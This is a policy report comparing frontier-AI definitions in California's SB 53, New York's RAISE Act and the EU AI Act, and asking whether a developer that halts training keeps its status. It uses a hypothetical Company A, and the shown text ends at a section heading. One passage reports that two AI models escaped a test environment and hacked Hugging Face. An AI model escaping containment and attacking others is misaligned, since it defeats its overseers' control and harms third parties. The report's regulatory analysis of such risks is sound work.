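# Who counts as a frontier AI developer, and whether a company that halts training keeps its policy role

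## What the label "frontier developer" decides

A frontier AI developer is a company that makes frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the leading edge of what such models can do. Since 2023, legislators, governments and the industry have used this label, or similar ones, to single out a small group of companies. The label can bring duties, such as publishing a safety plan, and ways to influence policy, such as a seat on a board or a channel to officials. The definitions are mainly meant to cover companies as they approach the frontier. It is much less clear whether a company that stops training frontier models still counts as a frontier developer under laws and institutional rules, and whether it keeps its influence on policy.

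The label matters to companies considering a halt in training because one argument against halting is that a developer who leaves the frontier gives up its influence over the rules. The political part of that argument is hard to settle, but part of it depends on the wording of a few documents, which anyone can check.

### Models, compute and FLOP

A general-purpose model is usually called a foundation model. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) uses the term for a model that has learned from broad data and that developers can adapt to a wide range of tasks. A chatbot that also writes code and summarises contracts runs on a foundation model, but a program that only composes music does not. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, uses nearly the same wording. According to *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a guide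 to the statute by the law firm Goodwin, the model must have broad training data, general outputs and a use in many distinct tasks.

Such a model consists largely of parameters, numbers that training adjusts step by step until the model predicts its data well. For a language model the data come in tokens, each a word or a piece of one. Every adjustment costs arithmetic. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and the unit for counting it is the FLOP, one floating-point operation: a single addition or multiplication, say, on numbers in the format that computers use for fractions. Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models* offers the picture of an abacus, where compute is roughly how many times the beads move. (FLOP measures an amount of work. The similar-looking FLOP per second is a speed, and describes chips and data centres.)

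For a standard language model nobody has to count beads. The European Commission (2025), in its guidelines on the EU AI Act, gives a well-known estimate:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six comes from what happens to each token. Running the model forwards takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working backwards to find how each parameter should change takes about four more. Take a model with a trillion parameters (10^12) and 50 trillion training tokens (5 × 10^13):

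6 × 10^12 × 5 × 10^13 = 3 × 10^26 FLOP

The formula suits dense models, which use every parameter to process every token. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, so using their full parameter count gives too high a figure.

The other method multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed, and the share of that peak they achieved. On the Commission's assumptions for Nvidia's widely used H100 chip (989 trillion operations a second at peak, half of that in practice), 3 × 10^26 FLOP would occupy 100,000 chips for about 70 days. The Commission accepts any method so long as the provider believes the result is accurate to within 30%. That margin is wide for a model close to a legal threshold, but it makes no difference for this one, because even an estimate 30% lower, 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP, is above California's threshold of 10^26 and far above the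 EU's threshold of 10^25.

Deciding which compute belongs in the total takes more judgment. The Commission expects providers to include fine-tuning, the further training that adapts an existing model, and the compute used to generate private synthetic data, even for samples they later discarded. The total excludes safety tests, because they add nothing to the model's abilities, and exploratory research that only informs the researchers. A company could therefore keep spending heavily on AI research after a halt without adding to any model's total.

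### How "frontier" entered policy

The word "frontier" moved from research papers into government documents between July and October 2023. In July, Anderljung and colleagues, 24 authors from universities, think tanks and companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, published their proposal. They defined frontier AI models as highly capable foundation models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. They acknowledged that this definition was too imprecise for a regulator to use. In an appendix, they suggested a cruder definition based on a threshold of training compute, with 10^26 FLOP as an example. They estimated that the compute alone for a training run of that size would cost close to $100 million or more.

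Later that month, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier safety. Their joint announcement, published by Google as *Frontier Model Forum*, limited membership to organisations that "develop and deploy" frontier models, which it defined as models that exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing models. This definition is odd if taken literally, because a model becomes one of the existing models when it is released and so no longer qualifies. The Forum has since adopted a different definition.

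The Forum's founders listed sharing knowledge with policymakers among their aims. In the Fortune article *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members…*, Confino (2023) described the Forum as a trade organisation that meant to help craft regulation, and perhaps the AI industry's first real lobby. The Forum now says it does not lobby. On either description, membership linked being at the frontier with taking part in discussions about rules.

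Then, on 30 October, President Biden signed an executive order on AI. In its main definition, *Executive Order 14110* (2023), published in the Federal Register, uses the term "dual-use foundation model" rather than "frontier" for broadly useful models that perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons. Companies developing such models had to report to the government. Until the Commerce Department wrote detailed technical conditions, the reporting threshold for general-purpose models was 10^26 operations, as in the July appendix. That was more compute than any company had used to train a model at the time. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, reports that in 2024 the most capable models had used 5 × 10^25 FLOP or less.

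President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). SB 53 still uses the same number. A new federal order of June 2026 also keeps the general idea, with a category of "covered frontier models". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* finds that some of the tasks the new order gives to agencies resemble those in the revoked order.

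### Four questions to put to any definition

Definitions of the frontier differ in ways that matter mainly after a company stops training. They differ in whether they classify models or companies, whether their test is fixed or relative, the date at which the test applies, and how frontier status ends.

Most legal definitions start with a type of model and cover a company because of what it did with one. SB 53 covers anyone who has "trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) prefers to define the company directly, with a trigger such as its yearly spending on AI research or compute. LawAI, which published the paper on definitions, prefers compute thresholds for now, usually combined with other measures. It argues that they are clear, easy to verify and better related to risk.

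That dispute over which companies a law should cover also affects a company that halts training. A finished model's training compute never goes down, but a company's annual spending does, probably quite fast, once it stops paying for frontier runs. A company with many customers still buys a lot of compute to serve them, though. A spending trigger might therefore stop covering a halted developer within a year or two, or not at all, depending on whether the drafters counted the compute that runs products.

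A test for frontier status can be fixed or relative. A fixed test compares a model with a set number, so a model that passes will keep passing until someone changes the number. Under a relative test, which compares it with other models, an unchanged model can stop qualifying when rivals improve. The 10^26 line is fixed. The current membership definition in the Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* is relative, because a frontier model has to outperform all others that have been in wide deployment for at least 12 months. The EU AI Act combines the two approaches. Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations* explains that the Act's test is whether a model's capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and that the Act presumes they do if training took more than 10^25 FLOP.

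Better algorithms get more out of the same number of operations, so increasingly capable models can fall below a fixed compute threshold. Two proposed fixes would affect a halted company differently. Anderljung and colleagues, who called the frontier a "dynamic category", suggested a threshold that falls by formula as models improve on standard tests. The company's old model would stay above that threshold indefinitely. The Center for Data Innovation wants a capability-based definition that keeps up with the technological frontier, which the old model would eventually stop meeting.

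Legislators and officials can also raise a fixed threshold. US export controls in the 1990s defined a supercomputer by its theoretical operations per second, and *Legal Considerations* recounts that ordinary machines became so fast that the Clinton administration had to revise the figure repeatedly. After a revision, a computer that had not changed could stop counting as a supercomputer. SB 53 allows for similar revisions, since the California Department of Technology has to advise the legislature every year on whether to update the law's definitions.

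Whether a company still counts as a frontier developer after it halts training often depends on the tense of the verb in the definition. If the definition covers any company that has "trained" a frontier model, halting doesn't change the company's status. The 2023 order put its model-reporting duty on companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop" certain models, which covers present activity and future plans. A company that had sincerely halted would have had a fair case that it was doing neither. But the order also required reports from anyone who possessed a very large computing cluster, one with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second for AI training, so a halted developer that kept such a cluster would still have had to report. Other rules set the timing differently. SB 53's revenue test uses the preceding calendar year, so a change in revenue affects a company's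 status only after a lag. The Seoul commitments, a set of voluntary safety pledges, apply to the companies that signed them.

An exit clause would most clearly settle how a company loses frontier developer status, by stating what the company must do or stop doing to leave the category. Without one, a company can still lose the status if an official raises the threshold or rivals overtake its model. The status can also end for every developer at once, as it did under Executive Order 14110, whose reporting requirements ended when the order was revoked on 20 January 2025.

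*Legal Considerations* raises a more unusual definition, under which a model stops counting as frontier once regulators know its capabilities and risks well enough. The paper's precedent is American chemicals law, where a substance counts as new only if it is missing from a list the Environmental Protection Agency keeps. This rule would suit a developer that had halted training, because regulators would come to know its one ageing model while competitors kept presenting them with new ones. It would also be hard to run, since somebody would have to decide when regulators know a model well enough.

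### Four kinds of halt

A halt, in the sense used from here on, is a developer's decision to stop training frontier models. That still leaves room for quite different decisions:

1. The developer starts no new frontier runs. Its products stay on sale, and it may go on fine-tuning the models it has.
2. The developer stops all training, fine-tuning included. Its products stay on sale.
3. The developer withdraws its products as well, but keeps its staff and its model weights, the trained values of the parameters.
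4. The developer abandons a run before the model reaches the threshold.

The difference between halts 1 and 2 is small for many purposes, but fine-tuning can be a large undertaking, and a law may class the result as a new model. Under the final version of California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, would have created another covered model. Under a rule like that, a company could announce that it had stopped frontier training, continue to improve its product through fine-tuning, and still be training frontier models in the legal sense.

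Halt 3 takes the company out of the market, which affects any status that depends on selling or deploying something. But the company keeps almost all of its ability to return, because the weights and the people who know how to use them are still there. A test of capacity might therefore include such a company. The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* has a test of this type among its entry conditions, which require evidence of the expertise and resources to develop or deploy frontier models at scale.

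With halt 4, there may be no frontier model. Developers plan the compute of a large run in advance, as Anderljung and colleagues point out, so a run that stops at 8 × 10^25 FLOP may well have had a target of 3 × 10^26. Whether its developer has "initiated the training of" a frontier model under California's definition is open to interpretation. In the EU, the same unfinished model is already at eight times the threshold. This matters mainly for a newcomer, because a developer with an earlier model above 10^26 has met California's definition anyway.

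### Company A

The definitions can be compared by applying each to the same invented developer, Company A. It has one frontier model, trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, the figure worked out above. The model was the best available when it was released in January 2027, and it is on sale in California and the EU. Company A belongs to the Frontier Model Forum and has signed the Seoul commitments. On 1 July 2027 it makes halt 1, which means it will start no new frontier runs but will keep its product on the market.

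| Calendar year | Company A's revenue | Events |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $4 billion | Year before the model's release |
| 2027 | $2 billion | Release in January, halt on 1 July |
| 2028 | $600 million | First full year after the halt |
| 2029 | $300 million | Second full year after the halt |

The figures are for the whole corporate group. They fall steeply because customers have better models to choose from each year, though a real company might keep its customers longer or lose them sooner. California's SB 53 places extra obligations on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Company A is still above that threshold in 2028 but falls below it in 2029.

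If a company halts training after releasing a frontier model, the model's training compute will be the same in 2029 as on the day of release, and the company will still have trained it. The model's rank, sales and revenue will have changed by then, and within a few years the company may also lose the ability to train another one.

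## California and New York: companies that have trained a frontier model

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, defines a frontier developer as a company that has trained, or begun to train, a large enough model. New York amended its own frontier law in March 2026 to use the same definitions. Under both laws, a company that halts training remains a frontier developer. It can lose the additional status of large frontier developer, which depends on revenue, but only after a delay.

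### The wording of SB 53

Three definitions in section 22757.11 of California's Business and Professions Code settle who the act covers. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the statutory text, which comes to this:

- A frontier model is a foundation model whose training took more than 10^26 operations.
- A frontier developer is a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model, and who "has used, or intends to use" that much computing power to train it.
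- A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Affiliates are companies that control it, that it controls, or that share an owner with it.

A company that halts training keeps its status as a frontier developer, because the test is whether it "has trained" a frontier model. The act sets no expiry date for the status and no procedure for giving it up. Selling the model or deleting its weights wouldn't end the status either, because the company would still have trained the model.

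A halted company could argue from the act's purpose that it should not be covered, but the argument would probably fail. In its findings, the Legislature says it wants to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". It also says that models from such companies may one day pose catastrophic risks, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". These findings do suggest that the Legislature thought it had left companies behind the frontier out of the act. But findings help most where the operative words are unclear, and "has trained" is clear. The act also sets up a yearly review to keep its definitions in line with the frontier, which would be unnecessary if the definitions moved with the frontier on their own.

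A company can become a frontier developer after it halts, because the compute total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for successful attempts at a task) or other material modification. For example, a company's best model might have used 9 × 10^25 FLOP, just below the threshold. If the company announces halt 1, meaning it will start no new frontier runs, and then uses 2 × 10^25 FLOP to improve that model, the total rises to 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP and the company becomes a frontier developer.

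A halted company might instead build its products on a rival's model, if the rival has released the weights. By definition, a frontier developer must have used the required compute or intend to. A company that takes a rival's model trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP and adds 10^23 of its own has used about a thousandth of the threshold amount. On the natural reading, this doesn't make it a frontier developer, although the modified model may well be a frontier model.

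### Abandoned and paused runs

Halting might end frontier developer status at once only in Halt 4, where a developer abandons a run before it reaches the threshold. Suppose a developer with no earlier frontier model plans a run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP and stops at 8 × 10^25. During the run it is a frontier developer, because it has started training and intends to use enough compute to qualify. Once it stops, it has used too little compute and no longer intends to use more.

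If the word "intends" refers to the present, the company loses the status when it drops its plan. The drafters could have written "intended", and their choice of the present tense supports this reading. The opposing reading looks to the company's intention when training began, because the company did initiate the training of what was going to be a frontier model, and nothing it does later can undo that. Courts must also construe the act "liberally" to serve its purposes, which favours coverage in a doubtful case. The present-tense reading still looks better, because a frontier model is one that "was trained" above the threshold, this one never was, and the unfinished run counted only because of the company's plan.

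A temporary halt is harder to classify than a permanent one. A developer that stops at 8 × 10^25 FLOP and promises to resume once its safety tests are good enough still conditionally intends to use the rest of the planned compute, and its announcement would be the obvious evidence of that intent. A company that describes its halt as temporary may therefore keep a status that it would lose by calling the halt permanent.

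Whether the newcomer counts as a frontier developer matters mainly for the whistleblower rules, because most of the duties in SB 53 concern a developer's frontier models and the newcomer has none. The whistleblower rules are in the Labor Code, where the definition of catastrophic risk covers foundation models in general. An employee who warns about the unfinished model could rely on those rules only if the company counts as a frontier developer.

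### Company A from 2027 to 2030

Company A finished training its model, so this doubt doesn't apply to it. It will remain a frontier developer unless the law changes, but whether it also counts as a large frontier developer can change with its revenue.

| Year | Revenue that counts | Company A's status under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | $4 billion (2026) | Large frontier developer |
| 2028 | $2 billion (2027) | Large frontier developer |
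| 2029 | $600 million (2028) | Large frontier developer |
| 2030 | $300 million (2029) | Frontier developer |

Company A therefore remains a large frontier developer for two and a half years after its halt. An earlier version of the bill set the revenue threshold at $100 million, and legislators raised it to $500 million. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for a hearing in the last days before the bill passed, lists this among the changes they made to meet the opposition's concerns. Under the old threshold, Company A's revenue of $300 million in 2029 would have made it a large frontier developer in 2030 as well.

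The test counts the whole corporate group's gross revenue from all lines of business. Company A does not belong to a larger group, so its revenue falls as its model ages. A lab that belongs to a big search, cloud or retail group could stop training, lose all its customers, and remain a large frontier developer as long as the group's annual revenue stayed above $500 million. If Company A lost the status but then moved into consulting and brought in $600 million in revenue in 2031, it would be a large frontier developer again in 2032.

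### Duties that continue after a halt

Most duties in SB 53 apply continuously or take effect after an accident, so a company that halts training still has them. Only the transparency report depends on releasing a model.

| Duty | Who has it | Company A in 2028 | Company A in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework, follow it and review it yearly | Large frontier developers | Yes | No |
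| Send the state summaries of risk assessments on internal use | Large frontier developers | Yes | No |
| Run an anonymous internal channel for safety concerns | Large frontier developers | Yes | No |
| Report critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | Yes | Yes |
| Make no materially false statement about catastrophic risk | All frontier developers | Yes | Yes |
| Protect whistleblowers and tell them their rights | All frontier developers | Yes | Yes |
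| Publish a transparency report | All frontier developers, with more detail from large ones | Only for a new or substantially modified model | Only for a new or substantially modified model |

The framework is a published document on how the company assesses and limits catastrophic risk. The act defines this as a foreseeable and material risk of a single incident killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, a model committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading its developer's or user's control. Some of the ten topics a framework must address rarely come up after a halt, such as how the company reviews its safeguards when deciding to deploy a model. Others still matter, because someone could steal Company A's weights and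 its staff may still use the model in ways that need monitoring. The company can rewrite the framework to suit a developer that no longer trains models, but it has to publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification.

California's act still covers a model that has been taken off sale. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses, a large frontier developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models in-house. Under halt 3, a company takes its product off the market but keeps its staff and weights, so it would still have to send these summaries if it kept running the model for its own research. The act's definition of catastrophic risk also includes risk from merely storing a frontier model.

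A company must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition of an incident is narrow enough that theft of the weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. An old model that customers still use can cause a reportable incident as easily as a new one, perhaps more easily if the company has cut the team that looked after it.

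The transparency report is due when a developer deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one. Company A may keep fine-tuning under halt 1, and a big enough upgrade will require a report, whereas halt 2 allows no upgrades and so leads to no reports. The company partly decides for itself which modifications are substantial, since a large frontier developer's framework has to describe how it determines when a modification calls for a report.

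The step down in 2030 is larger than the table shows because only large frontier developers can face the civil penalty. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. From 2030 Company A must still report incidents and avoid false statements about risk, but the act sets no fine for failing to do so. The whistleblower rules remain enforceable because an employee can sue any frontier developer, large or not, and can obtain an injunction and attorney's fees.

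### The yearly review of the definitions

Section 22757.14 requires the California Department of Technology to advise the Legislature by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, on whether and how to update the three definitions that determine who the act covers. For the definition of a frontier developer, the department must consider how it could apply to developers of frontier models "who are themselves at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". This bears directly on a halt, because Company A has developed a frontier model but, after halting, is not itself at the frontier, or soon won't be.

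The Legislature was probably not thinking of halted companies when it wrote this clause. The law firm Orrick, in *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), reads it as a guard against the law's scope expanding as cheaper computing puts more developers over the threshold. Another law firm's guide, Crowell & Moring's *California's Landmark AI Law Demands Transparency From Leading AI Developers*, includes a projection of about 30 models above 10^26 operations by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Most of the pressure to amend the definition will come from newcomers who think the law was meant for bigger companies, and an amendment written for them could also release Company A.

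Raising the threshold is the simplest amendment. If it rose to 10^27 operations, Company A's model would no longer be a frontier model, and Company A would stop being a frontier developer on the day the change took effect. A rival still training models with 5 × 10^26 operations would also lose that status, so Company A's halt would make no difference.

A time limit would target halted companies more directly. The definition could cover only those who have trained a frontier model in, say, the preceding three years. The effect would depend largely on whether fine-tuning counts as training. If it does, a company under halt 1 could renew its status with every upgrade, while one under halt 2 would drop out after three years.

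The Legislature could also take "themselves at the frontier" literally and compare each developer's best model with its rivals' models. Company A would no longer count once enough rivals had passed it. This test fits the stated aim best, but it fits badly with the other considerations the department has to weigh under the act, which favour definitions that are simple to apply, that outsiders can verify, and that let a company tell before training whether the law will cover it. A company can't know before a run how its model will rank on release. A time limit does better on all three, although outsiders can more easily see when a model was released than when its training ended. The department also has to align its advice with any definition in federal law or regulation, so far as that is consistent with the act's purposes.

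The Legislature has to adopt any update to the definition, according to *California's SB 53*, the Future of Privacy Forum's guide to the act. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection records that an earlier draft would have let the Attorney General adjust the definition by regulation. Legislators replaced that power with yearly advice from the department.

The process is slow compared with Company A's decline. The first yearly report after the company's halt is due on 1 January 2028. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, notes that California bills usually take effect the following January, and that taking effect sooner requires something like an urgency clause, which needs a two-thirds vote. If legislators acted on the 2028 report that year, the new definition would normally apply from January 2029. That would spare Company A one year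 of duties as a large frontier developer and the indefinite period of lighter duties that would follow. An amendment based on the January 2027 report could take effect a year sooner, but its drafters would be writing it before Company A had halted.

### What people have asked California to change

The department's first report is due on 1 January 2027. As of August 2026, California Agency Reports, the state's register of these reports, listed no filing under *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*.

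The California Department of Technology collected comments for the report through an online form with a section for each of the three definitions. It said it would review only comments received before 1 June 2026. Anyone could respond, including people who did not work for a developer, so a company that had halted training could have taken part on the same terms. The department told respondents that it might publish all the answers with respondents' names. Its consultation page includes none of the answers, so it does not show who asked for what or whether anyone raised the case of a company that stops training.

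*Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (Arnold and Bernardo, 2025), written more than a year before the consultation closed, comments on the expert report that preceded SB 53. Arnold and Bernardo work at the Institute for Law & AI but were writing for themselves. They praised the working group for recognizing that different AI policies merit different criteria for inclusion. For a company that halts training, that idea suggests using different definitions for different rules. There is good reason for a rule on reporting incidents to cover Company A for as long as people use its model, but no good reason for a rule on preparing for the next training run to cover it.

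In July 2026, two of OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and no disclosure rule in SB 53 applied. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that OpenAI then called for amendments to cover frontier models still in training or evaluation, with a duty to monitor them for serious incidents. OpenAI published the request in August, after the consultation had closed. The change would add little to the duties of a company that has stopped training altogether, but it could matter a lot to a company that abandons a run, because the drafters would have to decide when an unfinished model becomes a frontier model.

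In November 2026, separately from the department's review, the state government made a much broader set of proposals in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The state would set baseline standards for all AI companies, require independent testing through training, development and deployment, and gain the power to order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model in an emergency. It could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor. If the standards applied to all AI companies, it would matter somewhat less who counts as a frontier developer. The shutdown power would matter to Company A as much as to any other company, since its model is still running on customers' tasks, but a cap on self-improvement would not affect it.

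Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January 2027, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). The department's advice is due the same month, so a single bill could act on both his promise and the advice. It is worth getting the definitions right early because they determine which companies are covered. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, lists that choice among the decisions that will shape for years how California manages AI risk.

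### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, originally had a test that was more likely than California's to keep covering a company after it halted training. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 covered "large developers", defined as those that had trained at least one frontier model at a compute cost above $5 million and had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for training frontier models. Because that total could never fall, a developer that had spent more than $100 million before halting would have stayed a large developer permanently, even with no revenue.

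Governor Hochul signed that version in December 2025, but only after negotiating changes that the legislature would make later, known in New York as a chapter amendment. Legislators introduced the amendment on 6 January 2026, the second chamber passed it on 11 March, and Hochul signed it on 27 March, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment replaced much of the act's text with language from California's law. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that the final act follows California on which models it covers, while the original combined a compute threshold with a cost threshold.

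The Center for Data Innovation notes that the amendment also removed a rule on distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. Under the old rule, a company that had halted frontier training could have created a new frontier model by distilling its ageing one into a smaller, cheaper product. Now the smaller model seems to count as a frontier model only if its own training exceeds 10^26 operations.

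The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027 as Article 44-B of the state's General Business Law, according to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026). Its definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer match SB 53's almost word for word, so Company A is again a large frontier developer through 2029 and only a frontier developer from 2030. Illinois has since enacted a frontier law too, bringing the total to three states, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

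New York's duties are close to California's, with a few differences that would matter to a halted company. The amending bill, published by the New York State Senate, gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, rather than California's 15 days. Penalties rise to $3 million for repeat violations but, as in California, apply only to large frontier developers. The article has no whistleblower section. A frontier developer below the revenue line therefore has duties in New York, but the article itself provides almost no way to enforce them.

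New York also has a registration scheme, which SB 53 lacks. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying a share of the costs of administering the law. The statement lists the company's name, addresses, main owners and contacts. The company must renew it every two years, or sooner if the model changes hands or the reported information materially changes. Halting training is not a material change, because the form doesn't cover training. Late filers face a penalty of $1,000 a day. A new office in the Department of Financial Services publishes a list of the companies that have filed.

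Suppose Company A also sells its model in New York. It files in January 2027, when the model comes out, and renews in January 2029, eighteen months after its halt. The next renewal would be due in January 2031, but by then the company is no longer large and doesn't need to file. Until 2030 it also owes part of the office's costs, which the department divides into "pro rata shares". The act gives no formula for these shares. If the department split the costs equally among five companies, Company A would pay a fifth, the same as a competitor with a dozen models in training. It would pay less if the department split them by revenue.

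New York has no procedure for coming off the register, but a company no longer needs to be on it if it falls below the revenue line or leaves the state. The article applies only to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" at least partly in New York. A company under halt 3, which has withdrawn its product, could therefore drop out of New York's law while remaining a frontier developer in California, where the act has no comparable clause. If its engineers built the model in New York, however, withdrawing the product might not remove it from the law, because "developed" could cover work that finished years ago.

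New York has no equivalent of California's instruction to keep the definition on developers "themselves at the frontier". From 2028, the new office will publish a yearly report that includes any recommended changes to the law. It can also make rules to implement the article and consider extra reporting requirements, but the article gives it no express power to rewrite the definitions. Removing halted companies from them would most likely require new legislation, as it would in California.

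## The EU AI Act: providers of models with systemic risk

The EU AI Act classifies the model, whereas California's SB 53 classifies the company for having trained a frontier model. A company has duties under the Act as the model's provider if it developed the model, or had it developed, and placed it on the EU market under its own name. The classification does not depend on the company's revenue or on whether it is still training models. Company A would therefore keep the Act's heaviest duties for as long as it sold its model in Europe, even after it drops to California's lighter tier in 2030. Those duties would end sooner only if the European Commission raised the compute threshold substantially or accepted that the model had fallen too far behind the most advanced models.

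### How a model enters the class

The class has a long name, general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, and Article 3 of the Act builds it from three definitions:

- A general-purpose AI model, in Article 3(63), shows significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can go into many kinds of downstream product. The definition leaves out models that companies use for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market.
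- High-impact capabilities, in Article 3(64), are capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models.
- A systemic risk, in Article 3(65), is a risk specific to high-impact capabilities that can spread at scale and has a significant impact on the EU market. The impact can come from the model's reach, or from actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society.

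The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how it reads these definitions. The guidelines don't bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. With some exceptions, it treats a model as general-purpose if training took more than 10^23 FLOP and the model can generate language, or can generate images or video from text. Training Company A's model took 3,000 times that much compute.

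According to the European Commission's *Article 51* (official text as of 27 July 2026), a general-purpose model has systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Comparing a model with the best ones takes a lot of testing, so under Article 51(2) a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if it was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP.

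When the Commission designates a model by decision, it uses the criteria in Annex XIII, which include the model's size, data, compute, test results, autonomy and number of users. Under the Annex, a model is presumed to have a high market impact once it has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts.

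The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the requirement, or of learning that it will. The Commission expects providers to estimate the compute before training starts. Company A would have had to notify the Commission in 2026, before its training run began and before it had anything to sell.

### How a model leaves the class

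A provider can contest the classification by arguing that its model, exceptionally, presents no systemic risk. It might show from test results or forecasts that the model is not among the most advanced. The provider bears the burden of proof and can't rely on its safeguards, because the Commission considers a reduced risk to still be a risk. The duties apply while the Commission considers the arguments. If the Commission accepts them, the duties end on the day the provider hears of the decision.

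The timing of this procedure is a problem for a company that has halted training. Article 52(2) lets a provider present its arguments with its notification, and the European Commission assesses whether the model is among the most advanced at that time. Company A had no case when it notified, because its model was about to become the best available. By 2029 it might have a very good case, but it would have no notification to submit it with.

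| How the model entered the class | Formal way to contest it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute above the threshold | Arguments that the model presents no systemic risk | With the notification |
| Designation under Annex XIII | Request for reassessment, with new reasons | From six months after the designation, and again six months after each refusal |

A provider whose model the Commission designated can request a reassessment every six months, but one whose model crossed the compute threshold has no express right to request one. The drafters probably didn't intend this difference, but in its answers to frequently asked questions, the European Commission says it may consider information a provider sends after notifying, and that its decision may set conditions for a future reassessment. Company A could write in 2029 with evidence that many newer models had overtaken its own. It ought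 to win on the merits, because the definition compares models with one another, but it is less clear whether the Commission would have to give it a decision.

Article 52(6) also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, subject to the protection of trade secrets. As of early December 2026, sixteen months after these rules began to apply, no official list appears to be public, so outsiders can't check which models the Commission classifies as having systemic risk or who provides them. Keeping the list up to date ought to include removing old models, but Article 52 has no criteria for doing so.

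### The review of the threshold

The class is supposed to contain models that keep up with the most advanced, and the Commission accepts that this standard will rise as capabilities increase. The 10^25 threshold doesn't rise automatically, but Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend it when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The Commission would do so by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments in the Council object, normally within three months. This is much easier than changing California's threshold, which takes a new statute.

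Before the rules applied, France and Germany were pressing for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*. Bertuzzi also reported that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio was among the experts who supported a revision. In October 2025, the Commission's research centre published an outside study by Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), *Training Compute Thresholds*, which proposed regular reviews and a threshold that regulators adjust as the technology changes.

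Progress since then has been slow. In an internal note, the Commission listed the threshold review among its priorities for 2026 and set aside work on the criteria for systemic risk, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April, the Commission had still not committed to an update, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026). The July text of Article 51 still has the old threshold, which a note on the European Commission's undated overview page, *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, describes as "currently under review". No draft delegated act appears to be public.

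The Commission is putting a higher compute threshold ahead of better criteria for judging capability, but the criteria matter more to a halted company. A modest rise in the threshold would leave Company A's model in the class, whereas better criteria might let the company show that the model no longer belongs there.

### How many models are above the line

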